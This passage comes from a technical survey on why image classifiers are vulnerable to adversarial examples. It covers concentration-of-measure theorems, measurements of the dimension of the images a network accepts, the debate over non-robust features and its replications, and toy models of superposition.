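Other theorems do not depend on a model's error rate. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator produces each image from $d$ random normal numbers, as many image-generating networks do. The generator has to be smooth, meaning that if the numbers move by a distance $t$, the image changes by at most $Lt$ for some constant $L$. Then, for any classifier that puts no more than half the images in one class, a perturbation of length at most $\eta$ changes the answer for at least a fraction

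$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$$

of images. With $\eta=2L$ this is 83%. If the images are scaled to a typical length of $\sqrt d$ and $L$ is 1, such a perturbation is 20% of an image's length when $d$ is 100, but only 2% when $d$ is 10,000.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, work with the cube of all possible images, in which every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Let $U$ be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, with $U=1$ for a class spread evenly over all of it. If the classifier assigns at most half the cube to that class, then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of $\epsilon$, with probability at least

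$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

For $U=1$ and $\epsilon=1$ the probability is above 99.9%, although the cube's diagonal is 55 for images of CIFAR-10 size. The formula is much weaker for L-infinity perturbations. At the common budget of 8/255 it gives a negative number, which is uninformative.

Both theorems count any change of answer, even when the altered image really belongs to the new class, so they would apply even to a perfect classifier and to people. Fawzi and colleagues accept that if a smooth generator with a large $d$ described natural images, small perturbations would fool people too, on any classification task. They leave open whether people are hard to fool with small perturbations. If people are, natural images cannot come from such a generator.

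### Whether real images meet the assumptions

They probably do not, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, so natural images are concentrated in a tiny part of the cube and $U$ is enormous. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a large enough $U$ cancels their guarantee. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves a kind of converse, that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small region.

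Shafahi and colleagues also separated the effect of dimension from that of the data. They proved that when MNIST digits are enlarged by replacing each pixel with a block of $b\times b$ identical pixels, the L2 perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by a factor of exactly $b$. The image's L2 norm grows by the same factor, so the added dimensions make the task no harder for the best classifier. Ordinarily trained networks did become easier to fool on the larger digits, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found with enlarged CIFAR-10 images, but this was because of how they were trained. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have about as many dimensions as CIFAR-10 images, yet CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of dimensions.

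On real datasets, neural networks are much less robust than concentration would allow. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region of image space that contains 1% of MNIST digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. For a convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. Fawzi and colleagues calculated that, for any classifier, a perturbation of 10% of the image's length can change the answer on a quarter of CIFAR-10 images. Perturbations of about 0.02% were enough for ordinary networks and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one.

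Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a general way to estimate the limit from samples by searching for the error region that contains a given share of the data and grows least when expanded by the budget. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among regions with a flat border and found ones that grow less. For CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, they raised the estimate of the robustness that concentration permits from about 82% to above 93%. One of the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues studied in 2026 has a robust accuracy of 71%. Prescott and colleagues did not produce a classifier that reaches their limit, and learning one might be very hard, but their result shows that concentration of the data cannot be the main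 reason today's networks fall short on CIFAR-10. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also says that the sphere theorem probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### On and off the data manifold

The two-sphere experiment found adversarial examples on the data manifold, using an attack that never left the spheres. This is a counterexample to explanations, such as Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, that place adversarial examples off the manifold, where the model has seen no training data. According to Salvatore and colleagues, David Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold in 2019.

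Leaving the manifold still makes an attack much easier. Fawzi and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations that stayed on the manifold with unrestricted ones on CIFAR-10, using a generator's output as a stand-in for the manifold. The smallest perturbations that stayed on it were about 20 times as long as the smallest unrestricted ones for an ordinary network, and about four times as long for an adversarially trained network.

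The gap is avoidable in principle. Any classifier can be modified so that it first finds the image on the manifold closest to its input and then classifies that image. Fawzi and colleagues proved that the smallest unrestricted perturbation that fools the modified classifier is at least half as long as the smallest one confined to the manifold. Off-manifold weakness therefore accounts for much of the fragility of ordinary networks, but removing it would not eliminate the adversarial examples that lie on the manifold.

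### The images that a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues consider dimension in the model rather than in the data. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. They hypothesize that this set extends in so many directions that every image is close to it, including images of dogs and aeroplanes.

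They sample the set as follows.

1. Start from an image of pure noise, with every pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the log-probability of the class and move the image a step in the direction that raises it.
3. Return any pixel value that has left the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the probability passes 0.9, and keep the result.

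They then measure the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

One measure of a set's dimension equals 1 if all the variation is along one direction, and 3,072 if a set in CIFAR-10's input space varies equally in all directions. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. With the available number of samples, it gives only a lower bound for sets of very high dimension.

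For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 0%, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. For a standard ImageNet network, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave similar results, even for a prompt of random letters. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch between networks and people "exponential misalignment" because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension.

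A simplified model connects dimension to distance. They treat the set as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a space of $D$ dimensions, with $R$ as the root mean square of its radii. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac d6}-R\Big\}^2 .$$

The squared difference between two random pixel values averages 1/6. Each of the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds that full amount to the squared distance. Each of the other $d$ directions adds only the square of the distance by which the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge. In 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance is about 500 when $d$ is small, nearly the same as between two random images. Salvatore and colleagues give a value of about 50 when the ellipsoid extends in every direction, although the formula yields about 11 with the radii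 they state. Both values correspond to a distance of more than 3, while a perturbation of 8/255 on every pixel value has an L2 length of only 1.7. The model reproduces the trend, but its distances are longer than those of real adversarial examples.

The hypothesis predicts that networks with lower-dimensional sets are more robust and that random images lie farther from those sets. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. The squared distance from random noise fell from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets towards zero for the highest. Distances from photographs, checked for the truck class, were slightly shorter and followed the same pattern. A smaller group of ImageNet networks showed the same two trends.

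Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of photographs. Most samples from their sets still looked like noise, and the exceptions came from the classes with the lowest dimensions. In the network with 71% robust accuracy, people can recognise samples from the horse, dog and deer classes, whose participation ratios were 140, 133 and 80.

### Cause or redescription

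The correlation is weaker evidence for a cause than it seems, because the two quantities are not measured independently. The search starts from noise that varies equally in all directions. If a network is easy to fool, the search reaches a probability of 0.9 after moving very little, and the samples keep almost the full dimension of the noise. A participation ratio near 3,072 may therefore be a result of the network's fragility rather than its cause. The comparison with people is also uneven, because photographs of cats are only some of the images that people would confidently call a cat. People would also accept drawings and noisy copies. For CLIP, the search required a similarity score of 0.6, but real photographs reach only about 0.3 for simple descriptions, so they would not belong to CLIP's set.

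Dimension and robustness are also only partly linked. One network had a robust accuracy of 43% although the participation ratios of its classes ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, and the upper end of that range is barely below that of a network with no robustness. Large gains in robustness are evidently possible while the measured dimension stays high. This counts against dimension as a precise gauge of vulnerability, though it does not refute the claim of Salvatore and colleagues that full robustness requires a low dimension.

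None of the 18 networks was trained to lower the dimension, so an experiment that did this and then measured robustness would be more informative. In a related experiment, reported in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small networks one layer at a time, controlling how far apart images of the same class and of different classes lie in each layer's internal representation. On MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images, these networks resisted FGSM and random noise better than conventionally trained ones. But FGSM is a weak test, and the method shapes a network's internal representations, not the set of images it accepts.

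Concentration of measure has a stronger claim to be an explanation, because it shows how a model can rarely be wrong and yet have an error very close to almost every input. It does not explain why the model makes errors in the first place, and on real images the errors are much closer than geometry requires. Gilmer and colleagues similarly describe their theorem as reducing the question of why models are vulnerable to why they make any errors at all.

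## Third view: models rely on real but fragile patterns in the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the ease of fooling networks to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that are predictive but fragile. A network trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps, so it can rely on a faint texture as readily as on a cat's ears if both appear with cats equally often. On this view, a perturbation that makes a network classify a dog as a cat adds real evidence of "cat" that people can't see.

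### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ \ge\ \rho ,$$

which means that the number tends to have the same sign as the label. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if this still holds after an attacker has made the most damaging change in the allowed set $\Delta$:

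$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma .$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but under attack its average agreement with the label falls below zero, so it points to the wrong class.

The paper studies these ideas in a simple model with two normally distributed classes. Suppose each input has two coordinates. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The attacker may move a point by 0.2.

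| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Second coordinate | 0.89 | −0.89 |

The most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, which gives the score $x_1+40x_2$. It is right on 98.7% of points, while a classifier that uses only the first coordinate is right on 84%. However, the centre of each class is only 0.125 from the more accurate classifier's decision boundary, compared with 1 for the simpler classifier.

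Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary also depends on a direction in which the data hardly vary. In their example, that direction carried no information about the class, so tilting the boundary did not improve accuracy. Here, using such a direction raises accuracy by almost 15 percentage points.

For small budgets, Ilyas and colleagues show that robust training in this model learns the same class averages but replaces the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes the spread of the data, with

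$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ generally falls as the budget grows. The classifier then treats narrow directions as if they were wider and relies on them less. With $\lambda=100$, the weight on the second coordinate drops from 40 to about 6. The distance from the class centre to the boundary doubles to 0.26, while accuracy falls to 94%. Whether real image classifiers face the same trade-off is a separate dispute.

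### Training images stripped of fragile features

Nobody can edit the features of a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter.

1. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image, they picked a second training image at random.
3. They altered the second image over 1,000 gradient steps until the last internal layer of the robust network responded to it much as it did to the first.
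4. They gave the altered image the label of the first image.
5. They trained a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified test images.

After this procedure, the features that the robust network uses still predict the label. Anything else in the randomly chosen image is unrelated to the label on average, so it shouldn't help the new network. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

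| How the network was trained | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robust network as filter | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, ordinary network as filter | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

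Changing only the images therefore gave an ordinarily trained network some robustness. Attacks of up to 2,500 PGD steps lowered the 48% by at most two points. Networks with different architectures gave the same results, so the images were not simply encoding the filter's weights.

The robustness is limited, though. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, to test networks trained on such images. In one test with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 12.4%. That budget allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 0.87, so the test is harsher than the original ones and doesn't contradict them. But it shows that filtering the data is a poor substitute for adversarial training.

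### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The paper's best-known experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify images.

1. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They gave each training image a target class. In one version they chose it at random. In the other they took the next class on the list, so every bird became a "cat" and every cat a "deer".
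3. They used 100 steps of PGD, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to make the network predict the target class. Spread evenly, such a perturbation changes each pixel value by about 2 levels out of 255.
4. They labelled the perturbed image with its target class.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone, then tested it on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine, such as dogs and fish.

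| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score about 10% on either dataset. The results surprised people because the training labels look wrong or arbitrary to a human. In the next-class version, every image labelled "cat" showed a bird. A person who learned from these labels would think birds are called cats, and would get almost every test image wrong. The new network still recognised many real cats, and it could have learned what they look like only from the perturbations.

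This is hard to explain if adversarial perturbations exploit only quirks of one network. Suppose the original network gave a large weight to a pattern that doesn't help classify real images. An attacker could use that pattern to change the network's answers, but a new network trained on the perturbed images would learn to rely on that useless pattern and do badly on the test set.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether the new network had learned more from the perturbations or from the visible content. They shifted the test labels by one class, so that a network that had learned from the visible content, for example that "birds are cats", would score well. The new network's accuracy on these shifted labels was only 16.2%. When they used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, the new network scored 65.5% on the shifted labels and 5.8% on the correct ones. It had learned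 from the visible content, presumably because the perturbations no longer contained strongly predictive non-robust features.

The results also held up on CIFAR-10.1, a separately built test set, where accuracy was 55% for the random version and 44% for the next-class version. This is evidence against Tanay and Griffin's claim that overfitting causes adversarial examples, at least as a complete explanation. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, calls it an "unavoidable conclusion" that the features are more than overfitted noise. It says that these features, which people cannot recognise, help to predict the labels of natural images.

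### Replications and rival readings

The online journal *Distill* published six invited responses to the paper from other researchers in August 2019. According to the overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the relabelling experiment, and none of the commenters reported a failed replication.

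Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, proposed that some of the accuracy comes from robust features. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can shift it by only 0.1, so the feature is robust. If the labels are random, the feature is unrelated to them at first, but after the attack its average is slightly higher in images labelled "cat". A network could learn from this small difference.

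Goh measured the effect by training a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images using only ten robust features. Trained on the random version, the classifier reached 23.5% on the ordinary test set, so robust features explain part of that version's result, and 23.5% is only a lower bound on their contribution. Trained on the next-class version, it reached 6.8%, which is below chance. In that version the robust features still match the original class, so relying on them leads the new network to wrong answers. The 43.7% accuracy from the next-class version is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% from the random version.

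In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh also found a gap in the definitions. Adding a useless fragile feature to a useful robust one can produce a combination that counts as useful and non-robust, even though the fragile part carries no information. The original team replied to this and other comments in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They accepted that the definitions allow such combinations but argued that the next-class experiment rules them out as the explanation, because an attack would reverse only the useless part. The new network would then link the useful part to the wrong label and fail on the test set.

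Eric Wallace interpreted the result differently, arguing that the new network copies the old one. Wallace showed that a network can also learn to classify ordinary test images from another network's training errors, or from its predictions on an unrelated dataset. The labels look wrong to people in these cases too, so this kind of learning does not require adversarial perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the new network acquires the old one's features, and said that this was their own hypothesis. If those features were useless on real images, copying them would not produce a network that classifies real images well. This is a good reply to the claim that copying makes the result trivial, but Wallace's experiments do show that learning from apparently wrong labels does not by itself indicate non-robust features.

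### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to build perturbations without useful features. When PGD pushes a dog towards "plane", it may make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran wanted to remove such hints and keep only what was peculiar to one network. To do this, he trained ten more networks from different random starting points and looked for a perturbed image $x'$ that minimises

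$$L(f,x',t)+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y).$$

The first term is the loss of the attacked network $f$ for the target class $t$, which is small when $f$ wrongly predicts $t$. The second is the average loss of the ten other networks for the correct class $y$, which is small when they still predict $y$. A pattern that really indicated planes would mislead the other networks too, so the second term penalizes it.

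Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with these perturbations and with ordinary PGD. The L-infinity budget was 8/255, and the L2 budget was 2.5, five times that of the original experiment.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy after training on the perturbed images: correct labels | Same, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
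| Nakkiran's method, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time, but a second network trained on the perturbed images learned the shifted labels, as a person would, and nothing about the correct classes. Nakkiran concluded that PGD finds features but that bugs are also common.

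Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result and said they had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature, a qualification the original paper makes in a footnote. They had argued that fixing the bugs in models would not eliminate adversarial examples, because some exploit patterns that predict the label. They also thought the result supported their view, because the perturbations without useful features hardly transferred to other networks, which suggests that adversarial examples transfer because networks share features.

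Their reply to Nakkiran's suggestion that PGD merely lets some features leak into the perturbation is less convincing. They argued that if the leak were small, a network trained on next-class images would learn mainly from the visible content and do better on the shifted labels, but theirs did better on the correct ones. In Nakkiran's PGD experiments, the network also did better on the correct labels with L2 perturbations (33.2%, against 27.3% on the shifted labels), but with L-infinity perturbations it did better on the shifted labels (40.4%, against 23.7% on the correct ones). Both experiments show that a network can learn from the perturbations, but not that it generally relies on them more than on the visible content.

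Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Its images are the size of CIFAR-10 images and are either all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or +1 plus random noise of up to 0.1. One label in ten is wrong. A linear classifier can separate the two kinds of image perfectly even if an attacker changes every value by up to 0.9. But when Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its classification of almost every test image. The network had to bend its decision boundary sharply to fit the wrong labels. It was still robust after one pass through the training data, before it had fitted them. So overfitting alone can cause adversarial examples, although Engstrom and colleagues point out that the effect disappears without the label errors.

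### Usefulness under other ways of learning

Li and colleagues questioned whether non-robust features should count as real. They compared them to a backdoor, a mark that someone adds to training images of one class. The mark predicts the label perfectly but has nothing to do with the objects in the images. They argued that a truly useful feature should help with several ways of learning, as edges and shapes do.

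They compared ordinary training on labels with three methods that do not use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal descriptions to altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. They used the filtering procedure of Ilyas and colleagues to build two training sets, one with a robust network and the other with an ordinary network. They trained a model on each set with each method, fitted a linear classifier to each model's internal descriptions, and measured accuracy on ordinary test images.

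Because the methods differ in how well they do on normal data, Li and colleagues divided each accuracy $U(g,T)$, for features $g$ and method $T$, by the accuracy $U(T)$ that the same method reached with unmodified images. They then took the worst result:

$$\min_T\frac{U(g,T)}{U(T)} .$$

On CIFAR-10, this score was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. The original experiments, which used only label-based training, had given much closer scores of 0.854 and 0.823. Non-robust features taken from models trained without labels did not transfer well to other methods either. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

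However, the test is demanding, because the images filtered through an ordinary network mostly look like the randomly chosen starting image, so their visible content is unrelated to their label. A method that learns without labels is unlikely to pick out the faint pattern that is related to it. The pattern it misses may still help predict the label on real images, which is all that "useful" means in the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, so both papers can be right. Li and colleagues show that whether a network picks up these features depends on how it learns as well as on the data, and Engstrom and colleagues had already said that the dataset was not solely responsible.

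### Why a network can learn from perturbations

The relabelling experiment had no mathematical explanation until Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave one for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They assume that the training images $x_n$ are nearly at right angles to each other and that training continues indefinitely. An earlier theorem then says that the network classifies an input $z$ by the sign of

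$$\sum_n \lambda_n y_n\langle x_n,z\rangle ,$$

where the $\lambda_n$ are positive weights and the angle brackets denote the dot product. In effect, every training image votes for its own class, with a vote that depends on how closely it resembles $z$.

To push an image towards a target label $t_n$ of +1 or −1, the attacker adds the perturbation $\epsilon\,t_n v$. The direction $v$ is the weighted sum of the training images in one class minus that of the other, scaled to length 1. It is the same for every image. A new network trained on the perturbed images with their target labels forms a similar sum, with its own weights $\mu_n$:

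$$\sum_n\mu_n t_n\,(x_n+\epsilon\,t_n v)=\sum_n\mu_n t_n x_n+\epsilon\,v\sum_n\mu_n .$$

The $t_n$ disappears from the last term because its square is always 1. If the target labels are random, the images in the first term largely cancel, while the perturbations add up in the direction $v$. With 10,000 images and equal weights, the sum of the images is only about 100 times as long as one image, but the sum of the perturbations is 10,000 times as long as one perturbation. Perturbations 1% as long as the images therefore have about as much influence as the images. Since the original network uses the direction $v$, the new network tends to agree with the original. They disagree mainly on inputs that closely resemble a few particular training images.

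The assumptions of this proof are far from practice, and *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), by the same researchers, relaxes most of them. It covers any data distribution, any budget and the usual one-step gradient attack. The perturbation is again approximately a weighted sum of all the training images, with more weight on those that resemble the image under attack. The new network agrees with the original on an input if two simplified versions of the networks agree on it and it is far enough from both of their decision boundaries. More input dimensions always help, whereas more data, longer training and larger perturbations help only up to a point.

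This requires a very wide network, with a width that grows with the square of the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10, that square is over nine million, although about 100 hidden units were enough in an experiment with artificial data. Kumano and colleagues also report that networks trained on mislabelled adversarial examples have reached 92% accuracy on MNIST, 54% on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and 77% on CIFAR-10.

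These proofs confirm that perturbations can carry information about the classes and that a new network can extract it. They give less support to the idea that this information is non-robust. The direction $v$ is a difference between class averages, which people might recognise if it were stronger, so the mechanism is also compatible with Goh's leakage. Kumano and colleagues state in the first paper that they do not consider whether the features are robust. Both papers present their main results for random target labels, the version of the experiment in which Goh found leakage. When every label is swapped, the effects of the images no longer cancel out and instead train the new network towards the wrong answers. For that case, the first paper relies on the extra assumption that ordinary classifiers focus on non-robust features.

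In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) prove that, for data with a particular artificial structure, ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust feature and adversarial training shifts learning towards the robust one. They report supporting experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The proof shows how networks could come to rely on fragile features during training, but not how much of real networks' vulnerability this explains.

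### How much of the problem the features explain

Some perturbations carry a usable signal. This is well established, because independent researchers have reproduced the experiments and there is now a proof for simple networks. But this does not show that such signals explain most adversarial examples. Nakkiran's method, using the same budget as PGD, found a perturbation without useful features for about 99% of the images it attacked. Nearly every image therefore has adversarial examples nearby both with and without useful features, and the share that uses them depends on the attack. PGD follows the gradient and does nothing to avoid useful features, so they probably matter more in standard tests than among all possible adversarial examples.

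The filtered CIFAR-10 images give a rough idea of how much robustness a network gains when its training data contain mainly robust features. At an L2 budget of 0.25, training on these images raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2%, which is 56% of the gain from adversarial training. At a budget of 0.5, the gain was only 31% of that from adversarial training. These figures may understate the role of non-robust features, because the filtered images differ from ordinary test images. On filtered test images, robust accuracy at the smaller budget was 62.5%.

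## Fourth view: networks store more features than they have room for

Ilyas and colleagues trace adversarial examples to fragile patterns in the data, but they say little about how a network stores the patterns it learns, which is the subject of the fourth view. A layer with 500 neurons describes each input with 500 numbers, but there may be many thousands of properties worth recording. Researchers call it superposition when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. In this research, a feature usually means a property of the input, such as a floppy ear, that the network represents as a direction in the space of its neurons' outputs. When there are too many features for their directions to all be at right angles, changing one feature also affects others, and an attacker can exploit this.

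### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons, so its state is a point in a plane, and it has to store three features with strengths $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. It gives each feature an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1=(1,0),\qquad v_2=\big(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\qquad v_3=\big(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

The state of the layer is $h=x_1v_1+x_2v_2+x_3v_3$. Later layers read a feature by taking the dot product of $h$ with its arrow. For the first feature this gives

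$$r_1=x_1-\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12x_3 ,$$

and the other two readings follow the same pattern. A push of 1 along feature 2 therefore raises its own reading by 1 and changes each of the others by −0.5. This side effect is known as interference.

An attacker can use this overlap to change the reading of feature 1 without changing the evidence for it. Lowering features 2 and 3 by 1 each raises $r_1$ by 1. Because the three arrows add up to zero, this produces exactly the same activations in the layer as a real increase of 1 in feature 1, so later layers respond identically in both cases.

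In a larger layer, each overlap is smaller, but there are more of them. Random arrows in 400 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.05, positive or negative. If 1,000 features overlap with a target feature by that much, pushing each of them by 0.02 in the right direction moves the target's reading by 1. The small changes add up as they do in the linear view, with overlaps in place of weights.

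### Why training produces overlap

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks adopt such arrangements without any instruction to do so. Their model compresses a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then tries to restore it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the arrow for one feature, and $b$ is a list of learned offsets. Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on important features.

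The result depends on sparsity, the share of inputs in which a given feature is absent. Suppose the network stores two features in one dimension by pointing their arrows in opposite directions. When only the first is present, the reading of the second is negative, and the ReLU turns it into zero, so both come out right. The scheme fails only when both features are present, which happens in 0.25% of inputs if each occurs independently in 5%. The resulting harm is small compared with the benefit of storing an extra feature. Without the ReLU, the harm from interference always outweighs that benefit.

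With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

### Changing superposition and measuring robustness

Sparsity controls how much superposition forms, so Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and measured how robustness changed. They attacked each network with perturbations with an L2 length 10% of an average input's. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. It closely followed the number of features per dimension, which they estimated as the sum of the squared weights in $W$ divided by the number of dimensions. More training data would not necessarily help, since overlapping storage can be the best solution even with unlimited data. They were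 hesitant to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice.

Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis extended the experiment in August 2025 in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, varying how often each feature appeared, from 100% of inputs down to 10%. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. With a one-step gradient attack, vulnerability also rose with features per dimension, except for a dip where the networks stored features as pairs of opposites. Vulnerability therefore depends on more than the amount of superposition.

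These toy networks reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them, so "vulnerability" here means how much an attack increases the reconstruction error. The inputs also change with the sparsity, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this would tend to hide the trend rather than create it.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a paper first posted in October 2025, studied classification directly. Overlap does not automatically harm a classifier. If the three features above are evidence for three classes and the network picks the highest reading, then $r_1-r_2=1.5\,(x_1-x_2)$. The third class cancels out, and the network always picks the class with the most evidence. With four classes at right angles in the same plane, so that classes 1 and 3 are opposites and so are 2 and 4, the difference becomes

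$$r_1-r_2=x_1-x_2-x_3+x_4 .$$

Suppose the evidence is 0.5 for class 1, 0.6 for class 2 and 0 for the others. The network correctly outputs class 2. If an attacker raises the evidence for class 4 to 0.2, the reading for class 2 falls to 0.4 and the network outputs class 1, although class 2 still has the most evidence.

The main toy task of Stevinson and colleagues works in the same way. Each input contains evidence for $k$ classes, the correct class is the one with the largest total, and a linear network has to find it after squeezing the input into $m$ dimensions. They can compute the correct class after any perturbation, so there is no doubt about what counts as an adversarial example. To raise the score of class $t$ over class $s$ as fast as possible, the attacker should choose

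$$\delta\propto W_e^{T}(w_t-w_s),$$

where $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_c$ is the direction along which the network reads class $c$. Perturbations found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). That is weak evidence by itself, because in a linear network the formula is simply the gradient that PGD follows.

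Their controls are more informative. With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When they kept one class at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs. They also measured robust accuracy as they increased the number of classes per dimension.

| Size of the network's narrow layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
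|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

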